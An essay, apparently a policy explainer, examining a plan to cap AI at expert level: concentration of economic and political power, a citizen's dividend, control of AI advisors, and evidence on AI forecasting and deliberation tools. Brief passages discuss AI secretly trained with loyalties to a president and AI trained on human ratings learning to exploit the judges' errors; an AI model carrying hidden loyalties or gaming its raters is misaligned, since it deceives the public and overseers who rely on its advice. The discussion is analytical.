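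Power can become concentrated without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling. As AI becomes cheaper and better, each company has a reason to replace some of its staff, and a company that refuses may lose business to competitors that do. The state then collects more of its revenue from companies that own AI and less from people's wages, so it has more reason to please those companies. The companies can also use their wealth to lobby for rules that make it easier to replace workers. AI may also produce much of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions.

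People could lose their economic power once AI is good enough and cheap enough to replace workers, so a cap at human level would not prevent this. A long pause at that level could make it worse, because people might spend years working out what they wanted from superintelligence while losing the power they would need to insist on it.

Kokotajlo has the same fear. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that governments would have less reason to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed".

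The process might not go that far. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote, though most workers also have an interest in how the state treats pensioners because they expect to retire. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Both examples suggest that people without economic power can keep their political power if the institutions protecting it are already strong.

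### Plan A's economy

In Plan A's story, most people lose their jobs even though the cap holds. By 2036–37, when AI has stopped at the level of top experts, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Output grows by about 85% in one year, 2032–33. Kokotajlo expects the number of AI workers to double once or twice a year.

Human work could quickly shrink in importance. Suppose a country starts with equal numbers of human and AI workers, all equally productive. If the AI workforce doubles every year and the human workforce stays the same size, there will be 16 AIs for each person after four years, and people will do about 6% of the work (1/17). If the AI workforce doubles twice a year, this will take two years.

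Some of the plan's figures have since been revised, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consulting company. Both versions predict far more change than most economists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predict that growth and employment will stay close to their historical trends until 2030, and give an exceptionally rapid advance in AI a 14% chance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) gives their predictions for 2050 if that advance happens. The table also includes the most extreme of three scenarios from an economic model by Anthropic.

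| Scenario | Growth in output | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, very rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year by 2050 | 55% of adults in the labour force, about 10 million fewer jobs |
| Anthropic, extreme change | 15% a year by 2030 | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |
| Plan A, as 80,000 Hours describes it | About 85% in 2032–33 | 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37 |
| Plan A, as Hamamoto describes the October 2026 edition | About 50% in 2032 | 52% employed in 2033, 17% in 2038 |

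Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in one year and questioned whether people would accept such a collapse in employment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also calls the economic projections overly optimistic, though he thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

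However, slower growth might not leave ordinary people with more power. In the economists' rapid scenario, the richest tenth of Americans own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, even though growth is only about one percentage point higher than in 2025. In Anthropic's scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The public may fare worst if AI replaces many workers without raising output much, because the government would then have less money to support them.

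### Sharing the AI, the research and the money

Kokotajlo's main aim is to prevent a monopoly, in which one small group controls a giant army of AIs and everyone else's AIs are weak. Plan A's slowdown and published research let others catch up with the leading companies. By the late 2030s in the story, many companies in several countries compete to sell AI of about the same ability.

Even if everyone's AI is equally capable, some owners may have much more of it than others. Hamamoto reports that countries in the story agree to divide computing power and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that differences in growth rates matter too. If two economies began at the same size and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3)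 and could easily crush the other. The governments in the story therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

Several owners could also work together against everyone else. Kokotajlo admits that the result might be an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". Most countries would have limited influence over the rules, and Alexander describes those outside the original deal as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

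A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government would not take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal authority, that the companies are unpopular, and that no government that believed superintelligence was dangerous would leave it in private hands. The balance between America and China might survive a takeover, but one president would control every leading American model.

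Another critic objected more generally that the governments and companies in charge of any plan to spread power would always have a reason to prefer a similar plan that keeps their controls over others but drops the safeguards against themselves. One reply was that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments that includes some democracies would be much better than a single dictator. That is true, but it assumes that the democracies stay democratic while their governments gain control of the world's most valuable technology.

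Publishing the research is meant to help with that. Under Plan A, anyone could see almost everything that a company's AI researchers can see, including their training methods, and could run the same experiments. The METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make it much harder for a company to plant secret loyalties in AI that governments and armies depend on. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the incentive to find those loyalties.

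The researcher also concedes that full openness is "a very tall order", because some of the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The likely alternative is inspection by outside auditors, which the researcher has tried. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to remove before publication. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

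Even full openness would protect only against abuses that depend on secrecy. If a president openly ordered the army to use AI that obeyed the president alone, everyone could read the AI's training instructions and still be unable to stop the president. When Rodriguez asked whether public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said it would not.

Under Plan A, the government would replace lost wages with a citizen's dividend, funded by charging for permits to use computing power and robots. In the version Alexander describes, the dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. For the current edition, Hamamoto gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the American payment would rise from about 38 times theirs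 to about 111 times. Plan A calls this gap a concession to political reality and does not claim that it is fair.

Kokotajlo thinks the dividend would spread power as well as income, because it would keep some wealth out of the hands of a few companies. But people who live on a dividend have no work to withhold in a strike. The government could also cut the payments, and it would no longer need most recipients' labour or taxes. People could still vote to protect the dividend, so its security would depend largely on whether elections stayed secure.

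Kokotajlo claims that Plan A would do better than the other routes to superintelligence, not that it would leave power less concentrated than it is today. He accepts that a complete halt would avoid much of the upheaval. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. The 30-point difference covers everything else that could go wrong, including people using obedient AI to seize power.

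### Who controls the advisors

Whoever controls the advisors would have some control over what people conclude during the reflection period. For example, a legislature deciding whether to lift the cap might ask its advisor to compare the risks. The company that trained the advisor would have decided how much weight the advisor gives to economic growth, national security and the interests of future generations. The government that regulates the company might also have influenced those choices.

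Kokotajlo points out that letting the government inspect the companies would solve only part of this problem, because nobody would be inspecting the government. A president could secretly order a company to make its AIs loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. This is one reason Kokotajlo wants the public to see how companies train their models. But seeing this wouldn't let people choose their advisors' values. They might learn that every available advisor deferred to the government on national security.

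Who has access to the advisor matters as much as the advisor's values. Plan A would not let people download the models and run them on their own machines. Kokotajlo wants this restriction because terrorists could otherwise remove the training that makes a model refuse to help them. But citizens would then depend on companies and governments for every conversation with an advisor. A government that wanted to silence its opponents during a debate about superintelligence could cut off their access or read their questions.

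MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a partial remedy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They would spread data centres and the factories that supply them across democratic countries, so no single government could switch off everyone's advisors. They would also try to ensure that the politicians and executives with the most influence over AI are competent and accountable.

The cap would help close the gap in access to AI between company staff and the public. When companies develop new models every few months, their staff can always use a better model than their customers can. If development stopped at an agreed level, that advantage would disappear once the public had a model at that level. This is one of the best arguments that a cap would reduce the concentration of power, and it also applies to a halt at present systems.

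Officials might still have better advice than the public because they could afford more of it. Suppose a ministry ran 100,000 copies of an expert-level advisor for a month to prepare its case for lifting the cap, while an opposition party could afford ten. Both sides would have the same model, but the ministry could check far more evidence and anticipate nearly every objection. Since AI already persuades people better than expert debaters do, the ministry's case might convince the public even if it was wrong. To keep the debate fair, the state could give courts, opposition parties and journalists their own computing power, much as some countries publicly fund political parties.

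Kokotajlo thinks that if people had honest advisors that were good at forecasting, they could more easily recognise propaganda and notice when someone was taking their power away. That depends on who uses the technology on whom. In Plan A's story, someone invents reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take the test before elections. But Kokotajlo warns that leaders could test their own staff and dismiss anyone likely to expose them. He would not ban lie detectors, because a government might secretly build them and be the only one to have them.

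### What it would cost to confine AI to advice

If AI were confined to advice, people would still have to carry out decisions, so leaders and companies would find it harder to replace the people they depend on. A cap would do less to prevent that but more to keep one group from gaining a decisive lead. A state worried about both dangers would want both limits, but confining AI to advice across the whole economy would be expensive.

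RAND, an American research institute, has estimated the difference by comparing two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it is fully autonomous and can replace them completely. Across RAND's simulations, output grows faster in Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. RAND treats these gains as an upper bound because the simulations assume that developers have made advanced AI safe and put it to use successfully.

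If Tool World grew by 2% a year, Agent World's economy would be about 20% larger than Tool World's after five years at the average difference in growth rates, and about 13% larger at the median. Many people might accept the smaller economy to keep their political power. But if Plan A is right that output could double every year, the autonomous economy would be nearly thirty times as large as Tool World's after five years (2⁵ ÷ 1.02⁵ ≈ 29).

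The more the limit cost, the harder it would be to enforce. A company that let AI act alone could undercut competitors that waited for human approval, and a country that allowed this could outgrow its rivals. Inspectors would have to check in every office whether a person had really made the decisions, which they could not do by counting chips.

Companies could also obey the rule while employing very few people. A clerk who approved 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. The clerk would formally make every decision but would replace a whole department and could hardly understand most of its work.

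A narrower rule would preserve most of the economic gains from AI. Governments could confine AI to advice in the army, the police, the courts and the offices that run elections, require these institutions to have enough staff to judge each decision themselves, and let other employers automate as they liked. A leader who planned a coup would still need the help of soldiers and officials who could refuse. The rule would not stop people from losing their economic power, so governments would still need a dividend or some other way to give citizens a secure share of what AI produced.

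## What human-level advisors add over tools

A government that confined AI to advice would still have to decide how capable the AI should be. It could let AI reach the level of human experts and consult it as an advisor, or stop earlier and rely on tools that search, predict and check. The choice depends on how much the extra capability would help, which varies by task. People deciding about superintelligence need to find facts, forecast events, predict the effects of policies, reach agreement, plan strategy and answer moral questions.

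Tools and general advisors are hard to separate in today's software. Most AI forecasting programs, for example, are general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside software that takes them through a long research process, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. A government that wanted good tools would therefore have to keep general models about as capable as today's, but it might not need better ones.

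### Facts and forecasts

When people need facts, an advisor adds little to what tools can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. People can check such work by opening the documents. An advisor would help mainly by noticing when people had asked for the wrong facts.

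Tools also forecast well. For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used a program from the company FutureSearch to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. After five minutes it gave 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A team of expert forecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. Nobody will know for years whether 7% was a good estimate, so tournaments use questions whose answers will be known sooner.

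In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 AI programs answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. A team of top programs scored 1.25 points lower than the professionals' combined forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 higher, so the difference could be due to chance. A year earlier, the programs had lost by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every program. But in September, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

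In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it thinks several AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the betting-market prices they were given, so a program could do well on those questions by copying the market.

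Whoever is right about parity, a government that stopped AI development today would still have programs that answer precise, short-term forecasting questions about as well as good professionals. People deciding about superintelligence would ask vaguer questions about the more distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the programs' accuracy would carry over to those questions.

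There is particular reason to doubt forecasts about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, both people and programs that forecast other subjects well have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One failure Alexander lists is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly for a technology that changes so fast. Alexander asked researchers at the institute whether it would help to tell a program to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress. They said the program would give higher numbers for everything to do with AI without working out what those views implied.

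An expert-level advisor might reason about such cases better, but a government would have to wait years to find out.

### What people do with the forecasts

An accurate tool is of little use if people ignore or misuse it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI. Those whose AI discussed the questions and suggested probabilities were 24 to 28% more accurate than those given a weaker model that made no forecasts. This was true even when the researchers had told the AI to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. The result seems to favour AI that recommends answers, but the models also differed in ability, so it is unclear how much the recommendations contributed.

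In a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recorded how people used AI while forecasting questions about economics, business and international relations. Participants worked in teams of three but made their own forecasts. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 25.

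| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Betting market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of 13.6, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who wanted confirmation would have done better by answering 50% every time. The nine who reasoned with the AI were unusually curious and humble about their own opinions. Ming sorted people into groups after seeing how they worked, so the nine may have succeeded more because of their character than their method.

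Ming also gave 30 people an AI that asked questions and withheld answers. This restricts AI more than confining it to advice does, and it might appeal to a state that wanted its citizens to think for themselves. The share of people who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%. But those who would otherwise have copied an answer had an average error of 14.9, about the same as people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Given the choice, most people would probably go back to an AI that gave them answers.

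### Predicting what policies would do

Before a legislature bans phones in schools, it can ask AI what the ban would achieve. Vivalt (2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*) gave models the plans that researchers had registered for economic studies and asked them to predict the results. No results from these studies had been published when the models' training data ended. Half of GPT-6 Astra's 862 predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. When the prediction was just the average effect found in the other papers, half were within 0.082 standard deviations. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of results, and about 80% fell inside them.

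This is good evidence that a tool can predict the effects of limited measures, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a decision as large as permitting superintelligence. Almost all of the studies were randomised trials, most of the effects were small, and no one can run a trial in which some countries get superintelligence and others do not.

With a decision that large, even asking the right question is difficult. Suppose a parliament asks how likely a catastrophe is if it permits superintelligence. Parliaments are more likely to give permission when safety research has gone well, so the accurate answer could be a low probability even if permission always increased the danger. To find the effect of the decision itself, forecasters could estimate the risk under every combination of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in what parliament decides. Ten yes-or-no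 circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each decision, which is too many for a panel of people but little work for an AI.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

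A general advisor could help people decide which ten circumstances to include. If a program left out the most important circumstance, it would still produce 1,024 precise forecasts, but they would mislead the parliament.

### Helping groups agree

The best-known experiment on group agreement used a narrow tool. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the most promising one. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticism. The research involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

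The Habermas Machine worked from group members' opinions and did not check facts, so it could have helped them agree on something false. A separate fact-checking program would partly solve this problem. A general advisor could explain to one member why another disagreed, but it would also have its own opinions, and people might not trust it to mediate. They might prefer a tool for this task even if they had an advisor.

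Later research on groups of AI models shows one way that agreement can mislead. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion makes forecasts more accurate when the group contains different models, but not when it contains copies of the same one. Giving each member different evidence also works better than giving them all the same evidence. People who privately consult the same AI could end up like the copies, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that a single source that is always available and seems authoritative is a new kind of social influence. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect but found no consistent evidence that AI assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse.

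Adding more programs does not always help. In the Metaculus tournament, the best single program trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten programs trailed them by about 2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker programs.

### Research and strategy

Supporters of Plan A want AI to do research, but present systems still fall short at it. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 did all the engineering needed to answer the questions behind two machine-learning papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A different model did no better on one of the papers. Two papers are too few to measure a failure rate, and AI has improved since. But if governments halted development while this weakness remained, human researchers would have to direct and correct every project. An AI that matched human experts would, by definition, do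 such work well enough for those experts to accept it.

Kirgis and colleagues could rely on judges who had already worked on the same questions. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so an AI's research on how to align one would have no such judges.

In strategy, a general advisor has an advantage over a search tool because it can tell people what to ask, while someone using the tool has to know what to look for. Dai distinguishes grand strategy, which concerns the highest-level choices, from operational strategy for carrying out a particular task. He expects AI companies to concentrate on operational strategy. If an AI were good at grand strategy, he would ask it which questions he should be asking and what else he should be doing with his money.

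Tools are starting to do some of this too. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced systems can now pose their own questions about the future and estimate the chances of different answers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government.

With separate tools, people would have to combine the answers themselves. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, imagine that people might consult different AI advisors about morality, money and health, then balance the advice. For a state, balancing the advice can be harder than answering any of the separate questions. A defence program might recommend putting data centres abroad, where a rival could destroy them if an agreement collapsed. An economics program might recommend keeping them at home. Neither program could work out for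 the cabinet how much growth the extra security was worth, or suggest a different agreement that made the trade-off unnecessary.

There is little direct evidence that AI gives good strategic advice. Ming cites studies in which people with access to capable models did worse than the models alone, including a 2026 tournament on business ventures by Csaszar and colleagues. But investors can find out fairly soon whether a venture has succeeded, while a state deciding how to share power with a rival may wait decades for the result and will never learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

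### The checking problem

People can learn to trust a forecaster without understanding its reasoning, by tracking how often it is right. Suppose a ministry thinks a new program is equally likely to be one that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly or one that answers 60% correctly. If the program gets ten independent questions in a row right, the odds that it is the better kind rise from even to about 58 to 1, since (0.9/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58. A good record on questions whose answers are now known would also give voters a sound reason to believe the advisors that Plan A hopes they will consult, at least about similar questions.

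Moral philosophy has no such record because no event shows that an answer was right, so people have to rely on their own judgement. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. These ratings show that people liked the AI's advice, but they can't establish that it was better, which a government would need to know before relying on it.

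Dai's worry is that training could widen this gap. Suppose a company has an AI write a hundred answers to a moral question and keeps the one that human judges rate highest. Each rating reflects the answer's real quality plus an error, such as a weakness for elegant prose. If quality and error vary independently along bell curves, and q and e are their standard deviations, then real quality accounts for this share of the winner's apparent advantage:

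q² / (q² + e²)

If errors vary twice as much as quality, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth. The winner would still tend to be better than the average answer, but the improvement would look five times its real size. Dai fears that an AI trained repeatedly on such ratings may learn to exploit the judges' errors, which would be worse. He notes that researchers who use AI models as judges in training seem to run into a similar problem constantly.

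People can check parts of a philosophical argument. Software can test whether a conclusion follows from formally stated premises, and an opponent can look for cases where a principle has absurd implications. Researchers could also borrow a method from the forecasting companies, which give their AIs only old data and check how well they predict events that have since happened. For example, researchers could train an AI only on texts from before the abolition of slavery and see whether it concludes that slavery was wrong. But this would test only whether the AI could reach conclusions that people hold now. Someone who wants help with today's moral mistakes needs an AI that can go beyond those conclusions, and the test could not show whether its new conclusions were right.

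Another approach is to limit the AI to the user's own values. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral advisor that works out what a person's stated values imply in a particular case. The person could check such advice more easily, but it would have helped Aristotle defend slavery more consistently. Erler and Müller also describe a Socratic alternative that prompts people to think more carefully. That might have led Aristotle to question his values, though Ming's results suggest that people may not enjoy being prompted this way.

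Dai, by contrast, points out that work in philosophy and strategy need not wait for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do forty years of philosophical work in under five months.

Philosophy done by AI would take longer to check than mathematics done by AI. Software can check a formal proof much faster than a person can, so verification can keep up with AI mathematicians. In philosophy, people would have to read the arguments and think about them, and just reading forty years of work could take a human philosopher years. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for people who would accept the AI's conclusions without checking them, because for everyone else the benefit depends on how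 fast people can evaluate the arguments.

### The human bottleneck

Kokotajlo acknowledges that fast assistants cannot speed up human thought itself. He told 80,000 Hours that people would live through very rapid change, while human society would seem to the AIs to be bound by old traditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speedup in technological progress, with people unchanged, to a past century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

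How much time advisors save depends on how much of the work people keep for themselves. Suppose a public inquiry takes twelve months. Researchers spend eight months gathering and analysing evidence, and the members spend four months reading it, arguing and deciding. If AI does the research a hundred times faster, the research takes about two and a half days, but the inquiry still takes just over four months. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the inquiry only three times as fast. In general, if people do a fraction h of the work at their usual speed, the whole process can be at most 1/h times as fast.

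This affects the earlier calculation about how long to pause. Under Dai's assumptions, advisors that made the work five times as fast would raise a five-year pause's chance of success from 17% to 69%. But the work can go five times as fast only if people do no more than a fifth of it themselves. If they did half, it would go at most twice as fast, and the pause would have at most a 32% chance of success.

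People could save time by letting advisors summarise the evidence and choose which arguments to show them, but this would give the advisors more influence over what people believed. A longer pause would let people catch up with the advisors' work, but it would also give people who had only tools more time to do the work themselves.

### A citizens' assembly on superintelligence

Suppose a state chooses a hundred citizens by lot and gives them six months to decide whether to permit superintelligence. If the members have only tools, they still hear from experts, as in any assembly. Search programs find the safety tests that the experts mention, and a checking program flags false claims. The members ask forecasting programs from three companies precise questions, such as how likely inspectors are to find a secret data centre within five years. At the end, a mediation program drafts a statement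 and revises it after the members criticise it.

The members and their staff would have to think of most of the questions and fit the answers together. They might not notice that one forecast was based on the agreement with other states lasting and another on it collapsing. If nobody asked what would happen to the hospitals that had replaced their doctors with AI, the search program would not flag the issue.

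With expert-level advisors, each member could have help that only ministers get today. A nurse who distrusted an economist's argument could ask her advisor for the best objection in words she understood, and how the forecasts would change if that objection was right. The advisor could point out the conflicting assumptions and raise the question about hospitals. It might also suggest an option nobody had put to the assembly, such as requiring a new vote before each increase in capability.

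Eventually, the members would have to decide how much risk to future generations to accept in return for curing people who are ill now. Tools could summarise what philosophers have written about this. An advisor could show the nurse that her answer conflicted with something she had said the week before, or try to persuade her to change her mind. To limit the advisors' influence, the assembly could have members write down their views first, then ask advisors from rival companies for the best case on each side and forbid them to recommend an answer. The advisors would still need broad knowledge, but their role would be close to that of a tool.

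| Task | What good tools would give | What generality would add | How members could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Documents, translations, corrections | Facts that nobody thought to ask for | Read the sources |
| Forecasts | Probabilities for precise questions | Precise questions made from vague worries | Look at past forecasts |
| Policy effects | Estimates for measures like those already studied | A sense of what matters when nothing similar has happened | Run trials of small measures |
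| Agreement | Statements that most members accept | Explanations of other members' reasons | Vote |
| Strategy | Separate advice about each goal | Ways to combine goals, and new options | Mostly wait and see |
| Moral philosophy | Summaries of known positions | New arguments and objections | Use their own judgement |

Advisors would add most in strategy and moral philosophy, where members would find it hardest to tell good advice from bad. General chatbots can already do some of what the third column lists, so part of the gain from generality would remain if AI development halted at today's level. A cap at human level would add the difference in quality between a present chatbot's objections and an expert's.

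Before agreeing to a cap, a government could measure some of what human-level advisors would add over tools. It could give several assemblies the same evidence, with a dozen deliberate errors and omissions. Some assemblies would use specialised tools, some a current general model, and some a panel of human experts standing in for human-level AI advisors, which do not exist yet. If the assemblies with experts found ten of the problems and the others found four, waiting for better AI might be worth some risk. If the assemblies with a current model did about as well as those with experts, the case for developing AI further would have to rest on its speed or its usefulness in research.
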